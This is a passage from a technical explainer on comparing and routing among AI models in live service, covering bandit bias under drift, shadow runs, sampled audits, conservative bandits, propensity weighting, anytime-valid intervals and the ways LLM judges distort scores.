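| Model | Weekdays | Weekends | Pooled |
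|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 right out of 200 | 560 right out of 800 | 740 out of 1,000 (74%) |
| B | 704 right out of 800 | 136 right out of 200 | 840 out of 1,000 (84%) |

B seems ten points better because most of its requests were easy. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Ten times as many requests, divided in the same way, would give the same two percentages with more apparent certainty. Keeping each model's share of the traffic constant removes the reversal, even if the shares are unequal. If A got 20% of the traffic every day, it would score 80% and B 78%.

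A bandit changes the shares by design, and sending more traffic to the model that appears to be winning is enough to cause the problem. Suppose it divides the weekday requests equally and A leads by 90% to 88%, so it gives A 80% of the weekend traffic. By Sunday night, A's pooled score is 77.7% and B's is 82.3%. A rule that updates after every request would limit the damage, because A's average would drop below B's after about 100 weekend requests and traffic would start to move back. But many services update only once a day or once a week.

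The team can correct the comparison by measuring the difference within each period and then averaging the differences. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (Kim, 2026) describes how Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, does this for stretches of time with constant shares. With the shares in the table, the adjusted difference of two points has a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 1.8 if each model had answered half the requests in each period. Neither is small enough to establish that A is better. If the bandit had stopped using B before the weekend, the team would have no weekend data on B and could not estimate the weekend difference with any adjustment.

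### Thompson sampling that allows for the date

Qin and Russo (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, set out this objection to bandits and then designed a bandit to meet it. They consider an organisation that wants to finish an experiment by deploying one model. Each request has a context, which can be anything that affects rewards and that the choice of model doesn't influence: the day, the user's country, or simply the request's place in the sequence. Write $\theta_x(k)$ for the expected reward of model $k$ in context $x$, and $q_x$ for the share of that context among the users the organisation expects to serve. The best model is the one with the highest

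$$r(k) = \sum_x q_x\, \theta_x(k).$$

Common drift is a special case in which the context is the time $t$ and

$$\theta_t(k) = \theta_0(k) + \epsilon_t.$$

The term $\epsilon_t$ moves all the models' rewards together, and its values at nearby times are more alike than its values at distant ones.

Ordinary Thompson sampling treats all of a model's results as draws around one fixed mean, so it counts A's weekend failures against A alone. Qin and Russo prove that it can fail permanently, using a two-day experiment with two models and no noise. In an example of this kind, A earns 0.6 on both days, while B earns 0.5 on the first day and 0.9 on the second. Because the rule treats the means as fixed, one trial of each model on the first day removes all its uncertainty. It uses A from then on, even though B averages 0.7 over the two days. Making the days longer doesn't help. The models change places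 in this example, which goes beyond common drift, so the proof covers a wider failure than the one in the weekend table.

Their alternative, deconfounded Thompson sampling, works as follows:

1. Keep one joint distribution over the expected rewards of all models in all contexts.
2. For each request, draw a complete set of expected rewards from it.
3. Compute every model's average $r(k)$ in that draw, and use the model with the highest.
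4. Update the joint distribution with the result and the context in which it occurred.

At the end, the organisation deploys the model with the highest expected $r(k)$.

The correction for time comes from the joint distribution. In Qin and Russo's simulated week, each expected reward is the sum of a model effect, a day effect shared by all the models, and an effect specific to that model on that day, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Suppose the first results show that A's reward on Saturday is one unit lower than expected. The estimate for B on Saturday then falls by 0.53, although nobody has tried B that day, because most of the drop is attributed to the day effect. The estimates for A on the other days fall by only 0.13, because little of the drop is attributed to A's model effect.

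The third step ignores the current day, so even on a Saturday the rule looks for the model that is best over the whole week. This lets the system look up a request's context afterwards instead of while the user waits.

For any order of contexts, Qin and Russo prove that the expected shortfall of the model in use at request $t$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\iota\, K \ln K}{P_t}}.$$

Here $P_t$ is the precision (the inverse of the remaining variance) with which the organisation would know a model's average $r(k)$ if that model had answered every request so far. The factor $\iota$ is at least 9. The same bound, with all the results included, covers the model that the organisation finally deploys. $P_t$ grows in proportion to $t$ when the mixture of contexts is steady, but when Sunday comes last it stays low until Sunday, and more testing on Monday can't raise it much. For two models with right-or-wrong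 scores, the bound is at best about 5.6 points after 2,000 requests and 0.8 points after 100,000. These figures are only indicative, since the proof assumes normally distributed noise and a correct prior.

The proof turns on propensities. Thompson sampling uses each model with the probability $p_k$ that it is the best, so the expected inverse propensity of the best model is

$$\sum_k p_k \cdot \frac{1}{p_k} = K.$$

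An equal split gives every model a propensity of $1/K$, and hence the same inverse, $K$. In this averaged sense, the rule tests the best model as thoroughly as an equal split would, while sending fewer requests to the others. A greedy rule doesn't guarantee this, because it can stop testing the best model altogether.

The simulated week had 100 requests a day. When Qin and Russo shuffled the days, every method found a good model. With the days in order, ordinary Thompson sampling did not find one even after all seven days, although the final choice used a correct analysis of its records. The deconfounded version, an equal split, and a rule that drops clearly inferior models all made final choices with almost no regret. Of these, the deconfounded version lost the least during the week.

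More surprisingly, a deconfounded form of UCB also failed. Its bonus for a model includes uncertainty about future days, which Monday's trials can't remove. The model with the highest index on Monday morning may therefore keep the highest index all day, leaving the other models with no Monday results. Thompson sampling avoids this problem because it chooses models randomly.

So adaptive assignment can still work under common drift if the rule keeps testing every plausible model in every period and the analysis accounts for the period. The simulation favoured the rule because it drew rewards from the same prior that the rule used. In practice, a team would have to estimate the size of the day effects from earlier experiments.

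Lasting change is a harder problem, because the target $r(k)$ is an average over the contexts, which means over the whole experiment when the context is time. Suppose A is right 90% of the time from Monday to Saturday, an update lowers that to 70% on Sunday, and B stays at 85% all week. A averages 87% over the week, so both deconfounded Thompson sampling and an ordinary A/B test would favour A, even though it is now 15 points worse than B. Weighting every day equally is appropriate when the same daily pattern will recur.

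### How real effects vary over time

Some of the best public evidence on such variation comes from ASOS, an online fashion retailer. *Datasets for Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) gives running totals for 78 of its experiments at 12- or 24-hour intervals, and states that these experiments don't represent the company's business as a whole. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) reports weekday–weekend cycles and large differences in traffic in the same data.

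For 86 comparisons between a variant and its control, Kim measured how much the control's success rate varied over time and how much the difference between variant and control varied. Both are in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, with sampling noise subtracted. The typical standard deviation over time was 0.34 for the control's rate, or swings of about 40% in the odds, and 0.013 for the difference. The control's rate varied more than the difference in all 86 comparisons, by a median factor of 25.

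This supports both the objection and the reply. Changes over time are large enough to hide the difference between variants if shares vary with them, but that difference is far steadier than the level. The differences at ASOS were tiny, though. Their median size was 0.0032, about a quarter of their typical movement, so a variant's lead may well have become a deficit from one period to the next. It is hard to tell how often this happened, because in 37 of the 86 series the movement of the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

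Kim's remedy is simpler than Qin and Russo's. It models the log-odds of success for variant $k$ in batch $t$ as $c_t + d_k$, where $c_t$ is common to all variants in the batch. After each batch, it estimates $c_t$, discards it, and keeps only the information about the differences between the $d_k$. Thompson sampling on those differences then allocates the next batch's traffic.

In a simulation with ten options and a common level that jumped in each of 40 batches, this rule ended with 99.7% of the traffic on the best option. Ordinary Thompson sampling ended with 63% on average, and in 7 of 20 runs the best option got less than half of the traffic. Discounting old results didn't help, because the level had jumped again by the time Thompson sampling had adapted. But with constant equal shares, the ordinary counts identified the best option no matter how large the jumps were, so the changing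 shares caused the poor results.

When the gaps are larger, it matters whether "alike" means equal steps in log-odds or in percentage points. A's two-point lead in the weekend example is 0.20 in log-odds on weekdays and 0.09 at weekends, so under Kim's rule A's advantage would have halved. The ASOS differences are too small to show which scale is steadier.

Che, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation*, used the ASOS data for a harder test. They built 241 settings with ten options each, most of them synthetic, and judged each method by the option it chose after ten batches. They tested ordinary and deconfounded versions of top-two Thompson sampling, which deliberately gives some traffic to the options closest to the current best. The ordinary version beat an equal split in 39.1% of settings, and the deconfounded version did so in 51.8%. The deconfounded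 version's regret was about 10% lower than the equal split's when it won and about 11% higher when it lost, so overall it gained almost nothing. A method of their own, which replans the remaining batches after each one, beat the equal split in 60.5% of settings.

These results probably overstate how unstable the options were. Che and colleagues treated each period's measured average as the true one, so they counted sampling noise as real drift. Kim allowed for the noise in a simulation of 71 ASOS experiments and found hardly any difference in total clicks between ordinary Thompson sampling and Kim's own rule, with the two within 0.1% of each other in 58 experiments. But ordinary Thompson sampling finished with less than half the traffic on the better variant in 27 experiments, compared with 11 for Kim's rule.

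An ASOS variant is a fixed design, whereas a rented language model can change. Kim found the opposite pattern in the Open Bandit log, where the differences between promoted items moved more than the common level did, though the estimates rest on about three clicks per item per day. An update to a single model likewise changes the differences between models. In Kim's simulations, when both the level and the differences drifted, only the version that also discounted old differences finished with most of the traffic on the best option, and that share was only 60.5%.

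### Testing a model without serving its answers

A team can often assess a model before it serves users, although A/B tests and bandits are designed for cases where this isn't possible. In a shadow run, one model answers the user's request and the others answer the same request in the background. If the right answer becomes known later (whether a payment was fraudulent, say, or which department finally handled a complaint), the team can score every model on every request. Choosing a model then becomes the problem that learning theorists call tracking the best expert.

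A standard solution is the fixed-share rule, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1998. It gives each model a weight $w_k$, starting at $1/K$:

1. For each request, serve the answer of model $k$ with probability $w_k$.
2. When the results $r_k$ of all the models are in, raise the weights of the successful ones:

$$v_k = \frac{w_k\, e^{\eta r_k}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta r_j}}.$$

3. Take a small fraction $\lambda$ of the total weight and share it out equally:

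$$w_k = (1-\lambda)\,v_k + \frac{\lambda}{K}.$$

The last step handles drift by keeping every weight at or above $\lambda/K$. Otherwise, a model with a long bad record would have a weight so close to zero that it might need thousands of good results to recover. For two models with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the leader's weight can be at most about 2,000 times the other's, which corresponds to a lead of 15 correct answers. In the earlier example, A led by 47.5 correct answers after 950 requests at 90%, and would have led by 475 after 9,500, but under fixed share the weights reflect a lead of at most 15. When A drops to 70% and B stays at 85%, B should overtake it within about 100 requests, however long A's good record was.

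A well-tuned fixed-share rule has regret of at most order $\sqrt{(S+1)\,T \ln (KT)}$ against any sequence of models that switches $S$ times. META's regret bound for bandits grew as $\sqrt{K(S+1)T}$, up to logarithmic factors. With full information, the number of models affects the bound only through a logarithm, because testing an extra model doesn't take requests away from the rest.

With only a few models, faster detection is a more tangible gain from shadow runs. When B received 1% of the traffic, detecting its improvement from 80% to 90% took 18,800 requests and about 930 extra errors. Running B in shadow on every request reduces this to 188 requests and about nine extra errors, and users never see B's bad answers while it is the worse model.

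The comparison is also more precise because the models answer the same requests. If A is right 90% of the time and B 85%, and their mistakes are independent, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.22 per request. If B fails on every request that A gets wrong, plus another 5% of all requests, the variance is 0.05, and less than a quarter as many requests give the same precision. Drift common to both models no longer distorts the comparison, since harder requests on a Saturday or a strict judge affect both at once.

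Shadow runs fail when the answer changes what the user does next. In a conversation, the user's second message responds to the live model's first answer, so a shadow model has to continue a conversation it would have conducted differently. If a shadow model books flights or edits files, those actions take real effect. In both cases, a shadow run can assess at most the next step, and a model that is good at single steps may be poor at the whole task.

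The reward may also depend on the user having seen the answer, as when it counts clicks on a recommendation. In lending, only granted loans have an outcome, so a model that would have approved a rejected applicant gets no result for that applicant. A language model acting as judge can score unseen answers, but its scores can drift and may not match what users would have done. The Milan group's fairness score suits shadow runs much better because it needs only the model's own predictions.

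Running four similarly priced models on every request also costs four times as much as running one. The extra cost may be trivial for small classifiers but prohibitive for large language models.

### Auditing a sample of requests

A team can reduce the cost by shadowing a random sample. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, build a router for language models around such audits. Their method, DR-SPARSE, predicts each model's reward from features of the request and has to keep total spending on computing power and response time within fixed limits. An audit takes place with probability $\rho$ and reveals the results of all the approved models:

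1. At regular intervals, use the audited requests among the last $W$ to fit predictions of each model's reward and cost, keeping only the $s$ most important features.
2. For each new request, give every model a score: a low estimate of its reward minus a high estimate of its cost, at the current internal price of each resource.
3. Use the model with the highest score that fits the remaining budget, or a free fallback if no score is positive.
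4. Raise a resource's price if planned use is running above its target rate, and lower it otherwise.
5. If the request is one of those to audit, store all the models' results.

DR-SPARSE uses a low estimate of reward, whereas UCB adds a bonus to its estimate. DR-SPARSE can be cautious because the random audits provide the exploration. It sends traffic to a new model only after the model's audited results are good enough. The audits also sample at the same rate every day, which keeps differences between models from being confused with differences between dates.

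The window involves the familiar trade-off. A window of $W$ requests contains about $\rho W$ audits, so the error from sampling shrinks as $\sqrt{s/(\rho W)}$, while old results mislead for up to $W$ requests after a change. Apart from logarithmic factors and the start-up period, Lee and Wong bound the regret by terms of order

$$T\sqrt{\frac{s}{\rho W}} + W V_T + \sqrt{T},$$

where $V_T$ here includes movement in the models' costs. The best window is proportional to $(T\sqrt{s/\rho}\,/\,V_T)^{2/3}$, and the main loss is then of order $(s V_T/\rho)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$. These are the same powers of $T$ and $V_T$ as in Besbes and colleagues' limit for bandits. Halving the audit rate lengthens the best window by 26% and raises this loss by 26%. Cutting it from 28% to 1% would roughly triple the loss, which seems a modest penalty for 28 times fewer audits.

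Lee and Wong tested the method on 4,800 synthetic requests with four models and two updates, after requests 1,600 and 3,200. They audited the first 400 requests and 28% of the rest. With a window of 700 requests, DR-SPARSE achieved 97.6% of the utility of a policy given every model's true current reward and cost.

Two alternatives matched or nearly matched that figure. A router that learned only from the first 400 requests reached 96.9%. One that kept all its audits also reached 97.6%, and its difference from the windowed version was well within the margin of error. The test shows a small benefit from continuing to learn and no measurable benefit from discarding old audits. The test's updates may have been too mild, or the run too short, for stale results to do much harm.

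The audits also used a lot of computing power. About 1,630 requests went to all four models, which added some 4,900 model runs to the 4,800 that served users. At the typical compute levels Lee and Wong give, the audits would use about 1,860 units of computing power, against a serving budget of 1,488. Lee and Wong note that audits use computing power but assign it to a separate budget, outside the comparison. Most of the extra runs came after the first 400 requests, and these later runs gained only 0.7 percentage points of the clairvoyant policy's utility over the frozen router.

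Much lower audit rates can still be useful for detecting a change. At a rate of 5%, collecting the 188 results needed to detect B's improvement takes 3,760 requests. A bandit that gave B 5% of the traffic would take just as long, and would cause about 250 extra errors per 100,000 requests while B was the worse model. The audit avoids those errors but requires 5,000 background runs of B, and a team can estimate the cost of each. The team could also audit a newly updated model more often than the others, as Lee and Wong suggest.

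### Capping the loss from live tests

Where only live use will do, a team can still limit what exploration costs. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) starts from a default option that the organisation already trusts, and requires the total reward to stay above a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the default would have earned. With $X_{s,0}$ for the default's reward on request $s$ and $X_{s,a_s}$ for the reward of the model in use, the rule must keep the budget

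$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} X_{s,a_s} - (1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{t} X_{s,0}$$

at or above zero after every request. Checking it only at the end wouldn't allow a better guarantee on regret in the standard setting, so there is little reason to accept the weaker protection.

Suppose the trusted model is right 90% of the time and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Each request it answers adds an average of 0.09 to the budget, while a request sent to an unknown challenger could use up as much as 0.81. The trusted model must therefore answer nine requests for every one sent to the challenger, or 99 if $\alpha$ is 0.01. These ratios hold only while the team knows nothing about the challenger. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, once results show that the challenger is right at least 81% of the time, using it no longer reduces the budget on average, and the cap stops restricting the tests.

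The original work guarantees the cap with high probability for expected rewards, and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the cap to the rewards the rule collects. Collected rewards are closer to what a user or regulator would notice, since a loss does the same harm whether it comes from bad luck or a bad choice.

The cap is relative to the trusted model's accuracy, so it allows worse service when drift lowers that accuracy. If a change in the requests lowers the trusted model's accuracy from 90% to 70%, a service that is right 63% of the time still complies. A team that has promised a fixed standard needs a separate check against that standard.

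An out-of-date estimate of the trusted model causes the opposite problem. If the rule still uses 90% after the model has dropped to 70%, each request the model answers takes 0.11 out of the budget. A reserve built up over 1,000 good requests would last about 820 more. The rule would then allow no further tests and use only the model that had got worse.

Shadow runs can prevent this where the trusted model's answers are easy to score. The team needs to run the trusted model in the background only on requests that another model serves, which are at most one in ten at first when $\alpha$ is 0.1. The team then has a current result from the trusted model on every request and can calculate the budget without guessing.

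## Can a bandit's records show how reliable a model is?

A bandit can earn a high reward without showing how often each model fails. A team may need to know this to promise customers a standard of reliability, satisfy an auditor, or decide whether the second-best model is fit to take over. A bandit keeps regret low partly by using models that seem worse less often, which makes its estimates of their failure rates less precise.

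Suppose model B is right 85% of the time and the best model is right 90% of the time. Each use of B instead of the best model adds 0.05 errors on average. The squared standard error of B's measured accuracy is 0.1275 divided by the number of results, so halving the number of results halves the extra errors but doubles the squared standard error. A hundred results add five errors on average and give a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 0.7 points takes 2,500 results, which add 125 errors on average.

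*Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) calls the two goals "inherently misaligned" and builds on work by Simchi-Levi and Wang, who identified when a rule can't improve on either goal without doing worse on the other. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves a similar limit for experiments in which one user's treatment affects other users. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence, 2015) concludes that bandits are better suited to finding the best option than to comparing every option with every other, though it cites a real case in which such comparisons were still feasible.

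### Why the averages are biased

A bandit's averages can be wrong even when every single result is correct. Let models A and B each be right half the time. Each answers one request, and the third request goes to whichever did better, with a coin toss if they are level. The four possible starts are equally likely:

| First two results | Third request | A's expected final average |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | A or B, by coin toss | 0.875 |
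| A right, B wrong | A | 0.75 |
| A wrong, B right | B | 0 |
| Both wrong | A or B, by coin toss | 0.125 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, although A's true success rate is 0.5. By symmetry, the same holds for B. The bandit tries a model again after a lucky start, which tends to bring the model's average back down, but it often doesn't retry a model after an unlucky start, so the low average remains.

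Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens when two conditions hold. First, if the rule would choose a model, it would still choose that model had its average been higher over the same number of results. Second, when the rule passes over a model, that model's past results don't affect which other model it picks. With only two models, the first condition is enough. Epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and a common version of UCB meet both.

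The model with the higher success rate can have the more biased average. If A is right 90% of the time and B 85%, and ties go to A, then A's expected average after three requests is 3.8 percentage points too low and B's is 0.6, according to the formulas of Nie and colleagues.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula. With $\hat\mu_k$ for model $k$'s average and $N_k$ for its number of results,

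$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k] - \mu_k = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_k, N_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]}.$$

The bias is negative when higher averages tend to come with longer records. In the example, dividing the covariance of 0.09375 by the expected number of results, 1.5, gives the shortfall of 0.0625.

Shin and colleagues also say the earlier result misleads practitioners, because it covers only a model and a time fixed in advance. Teams usually report on the model that won, often when the results look good, and both habits raise the average. If the team in the example reports the average of whichever model leads after the third request, the expected figure is 0.6875.

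Stopping on a failure exaggerates the failure rate in the same way. If a model fails 1% of the time and the team ends the trial at the first failure, the recorded failure rate averages 4.7%. So a bandit's records tend to understate the reliability of models it abandoned early and can overstate the reliability of the one it selected. Overstating is the more dangerous error if the figure will be used in a promise to customers.

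The bias is small in long records. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that splits traffic equally for the first half and then gives 90% to the leader. If two models in such a trial are both right 90% of the time, the bias after 10,000 requests is less than 0.1 percentage points. The ordinary confidence interval is a bigger concern. In the paper's simulations, intervals around plain averages contained the true value much less often than they should have when the options were equal or nearly equal.

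### Weighting results by propensity

If the rule assigns requests at random with known propensities, the team can remove the sampling bias. Let $p_t(k)$ be the probability that request $t$ goes to model $k$. The basic method, inverse propensity weighting, works as follows:

1. Record $p_t(k)$ before making the assignment.
2. If model $k$ gets the request, divide its reward by $p_t(k)$. Otherwise, enter a score of zero.
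3. Average the scores over all $T$ requests, including those that other models answered.

A success at a propensity of 5% counts as 20, because it also represents the 19 similar requests that the model didn't get. The expected score is $p_t(k)$ times $\mu_t(k)/p_t(k)$, which is the model's true success rate at that request. This holds only if the propensity is above zero for every request. In the three-request example, a trailing model has no chance of getting the third request, so weighting can't correct its average.

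The method is very noisy, because it multiplies every success by a large number. A doubly robust estimate starts from a prediction $\hat m_t$, such as the model's average so far, and inflates only the difference between the result and that prediction:

$$\hat m_t + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_t = k\}}{p_t(k)}\,(r_t - \hat m_t).$$

The second term is zero when another model gets the request. A poor prediction doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the prediction uses only earlier results. A good prediction makes the second term small and the estimate more precise.

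Even then, a single score has a variance of roughly $\sigma^2/p_t(k)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward. A score from when the model got 1% of the traffic has 50 times the variance of one from when it got 50%. Hadad and colleagues therefore average the doubly robust scores with adaptive weights. The simplest weight is proportional to $\sqrt{p_t(k)}$, which makes every request contribute the same variance. They prove that the usual normal-curve intervals then become accurate in long experiments, provided the length is fixed in advance, rewards don't drift, and propensities shrink more slowly than $1/t$.

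When rewards drift, these methods estimate different quantities. Suppose B gets 50% of the first 5,000 requests and 1% of the next 5,000. The doubly robust and adaptive rows below use a prediction of 90%.

| Method | Standard error if B stays at 90% | Weight on the second half | Expected estimate if B drops to 70% halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.6 points | 2% | 89.6% |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 6.7 points | 50% | 80% |
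| Doubly robust | 2.1 points | 50% | 80% |
| Adaptive weights | 0.7 points | 12% | 87.5% |

None of these methods gives B's current accuracy of 70%. The two that weight each half equally estimate the average over the whole period. The two with small standard errors get their precision mostly from the first half, when B had plenty of traffic, so a drop in the second half barely changes their estimates. A team that wants B's current accuracy has to use recent requests alone. If B receives 1% of traffic, the last 1,000 requests contain about ten results for B, and even a plain average of those has a standard error of more than nine points.

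### Intervals for a team that keeps checking

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one sample size chosen beforehand. A team that checks a dashboard every day and acts when the figures seem clear has many opportunities to be misled by chance. In the study of judge drift, Yitao Li also tested the common practice of repeating a 5% significance test on a rolling window after every result. It raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

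A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $[L_t, U_t]$ that are all correct at once with high probability:

$$\Pr(L_t \le \mu \le U_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 0.95.$$

The team can check it after every request and stop whenever it likes. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, construct such sequences from bandit records by imagining a series of bets. For a lower limit:

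1. Take a candidate value for the model's success rate, and start an imaginary gambler with one dollar.
2. At each request, the gambler bets that the propensity-weighted score will exceed the candidate value, choosing the stake from past results only.
3. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%.
4. Reject every candidate whose gambler has reached 20 dollars. The lowest one left is the limit.

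Applying the same procedure to failures gives an upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval requires a threshold of 40 dollars on each side.

This version assumes a constant success rate. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show that it misses the true value after an abrupt change at the thousandth step. They also provide a version that allows any pattern of drift, but it covers the model's average over all requests so far. If a model is right 90% of the time for 10,000 requests and 70% for the next 1,000, that average is still 88.2%. A valid interval around 88.2% would not help the people getting wrong answers now. The team could start a new sequence each week, but the intervals would be wider.

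Both versions also require that rewards don't depend on which models answered earlier requests. If bad answers drive away the users with hard questions, the intervals still describe the service as the bandit ran it, but they no longer show what would have happened if one model had answered every request.

UCB's records don't allow propensity weighting. Given the results so far, the model with the highest index gets the next request with certainty, so its propensity is 1 and every other model's is 0. The records therefore contain no random assignments for estimating how the unused models would have done.

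Plain averages from UCB can still be useful if rewards are fixed. *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (2024) proves that UCB is then stable, meaning that the number of times it uses each option settles close to a predictable value in long runs, and that this makes ordinary large-sample intervals valid. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) warns that standard methods can give badly distorted conclusions without stability. A model that changes while UCB is not using it breaks the assumption of fixed rewards. The simplest remedy is to assign a small share of requests at random. With two models and a random share of 2%, each model always has a propensity of at least 1%.

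### Proving that failures are rare

Hadad and colleagues found that their intervals worked well even when the worst of three options had only about 50 results in 100,000 rounds. Fifty results may be enough to show that a model is mediocre, but not that it is safe, because even with no failures the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 5.8%.

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails at most once in a thousand requests, the team needs enough failure-free trials that a worse model would have been unlikely to produce them:

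$$(1 - 0.001)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

A model with 1% of the traffic takes about 300,000 total requests to collect these results, while a leader with 99% takes just over 3,000. The team can therefore certify the model in use long before the one that would replace it. To certify the model with 1% of the traffic for a group that makes up 1% of users, the team would need about 30 million requests.

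These figures apply only if the model never fails during the trials. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. A model that fails once in 2,000 requests meets the standard comfortably, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure.

No weighting method adds information about rare failures either. If a model has had no failures, its weighted failure count is also zero, whatever the propensities were.

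The model, the requests and the scoring also have to stay the same throughout. The release behind the name deepseek-chat changed about every two months. A service needs 5,000 requests a day to collect 300,000 in that time. A service with less traffic would combine results from different models under one name. A shadow run, where possible, needs only 3,000 requests.

### Results that arrive late or never

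All these calculations treat the reward as a correct and prompt record of whether the model did its job, but it is often inaccurate and late. In *Multi-Armed Bandit Strategies for Non-Stationary Reward Distributions and Delayed Feedback Processes* (Liu, Downe and Reid, 2019), a team at the Canadian grocer Loblaw studied how to choose among algorithms that forecast which products a shop will have in stock. The reward is the fill rate, the share of items that are in stock when staff assemble an order. In the simulation, each shop keeps the same algorithm for 50 items before any results come back. The team's rule gives most shops the algorithm that did best in the latest results. It had lower regret than the standard rules when performance rose and fell over time.

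Delayed results increase the number of correct answers lost after a change. When A dropped from 90% to 70% and B stayed at 85%, a rule with a memory of 100 requests lost about four correct answers before it switched. If every result arrives 1,000 requests late, the rule loses another 150. A faster detector can't reduce this extra loss, because the evidence of the change hasn't arrived yet.

Uneven delays also distort comparisons. A payment may count as legitimate until somebody reports a fraud, which can take weeks. A fraud model that went into service last Monday will then look nearly perfect because nobody has yet reported the frauds it missed, and a bandit will send it more payments. The team can prevent this by waiting the same fixed period before counting each payment, whichever model handled it.

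Some results never reach the bandit because many users don't leave ratings. Suppose 10% of users who get a wrong answer leave a rating, but only 2% of those who get a right one do. A model that is right 90% of the time will then have 64% positive ratings, and one that is right 85% of the time will have 53%. These percentages rank the models correctly but are far below their true accuracy. Now suppose the weaker model writes so persuasively that only 5% of users who get a wrong answer from it leave a rating. Its share of positive ratings rises to 69%, and the bandit chooses it more often than the better model.

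Propensity weighting doesn't correct this, because it accounts for who got which model, not for who left a rating. The team could have people grade a random sample of answers instead. If the team records the probability that each answer was selected, it can divide each result by both that probability and the propensity.

The measure may also be too narrow. An algorithm could raise Loblaw's fill rate by leaving every doubtful product off the website. A pass mark also scores every failure as zero, however severe, so the Milan group's fairness test treats small and enormous gaps in bail alike. Suppose model A fails on 1% of requests and each failure costs a dollar, while model B fails on 0.9%, but one in ten of its failures costs 100 dollars. A bandit that counts passes will settle on B, which loses almost ten times as much money. The team could use the cost as the reward, but rare, expensive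 failures make the average cost noisy. Separate limits on severe failures are easier to check.

### How judges' errors distort the figures

When a language model marks the answers, its mistakes affect both the level and the comparison. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers: $q_1$, the share of correct answers it passes, and $q_0$, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. If a model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge passes a share

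$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0).$$

If the judge has $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 72%. A 20-point drop in accuracy therefore lowers the score by only 12 points, so a change detector will take longer to detect it.

If people mark a sample of the same answers, the team can estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ and solve the equation for $\theta$. Lee and colleagues show that this removes most of the bias, and they provide intervals that include the uncertainty about the judge. But the correction divides that uncertainty by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ (Youden's index), so the estimate is very imprecise when the judge is weak.

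The correction is almost useless when failures are rare. If a model is right 99.9% of the time, the judge above marks about 10% of its answers wrong, nearly all of them mistakenly. To get the corrected accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points, the team would need about 960,000 answers that people had marked correct to measure $q_1$ alone. If the team instead estimated accuracy directly from human marks, about 3,800 answers would give the same margin.

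When the model being assessed is moderately accurate, a good judge can save human work. If the judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, it must be right more than about 85% of the time to be worth calibrating, even in the most favourable case. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and none was good enough to beat using the human marks alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

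The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors whichever model wrote the answer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where this assumption fails badly. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw marks of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared estimate of the judge's errors widened the false deficit to 33 points. A method that used human marks for each model separately got the order right but overstated Gemma's lead, at about 15 points. A bandit using this judge's marks as rewards would have moved traffic to the worse model, and more data would have reinforced the error.

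The same problem affects updates of a single system. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Jiapeng Li compared 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents on 250 software problems, using the projects' own tests as the reference. Three unchanged judges each assessed every pair, giving 60 comparisons. In 32 of these, the judge's error rates differed detectably between the two versions. In eight of the 60, the judge's verdicts indicated an upgrade that the tests couldn't establish. The judges also accepted a larger share of the failed patches from more capable agents, so they may overstate those agents' reliability in particular. The tests are an imperfect reference, and human review of the patches is still to come. But in a separate customer-service experiment, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalized a procedural habit that didn't affect the outcome.

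Old calibration data can make such comparisons worse. Let $J$ be Youden's index for the judge on the old version, $D$ the true improvement, and $\delta$ the part of the judged difference that comes from the change in the judge's error rates. The judged improvement is $JD + \delta$, and correcting it with the old error rates gives $D + \delta/J$. For example, if $D$ is two points, $J$ is 0.5, and $\delta$ is minus two points, then the judged result is a decline of one point and the corrected result is a decline of two. In Jiapeng Li's coding data, reusing the old calibration raised the typical error of a comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5.

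### Telling a changed judge from a changed model

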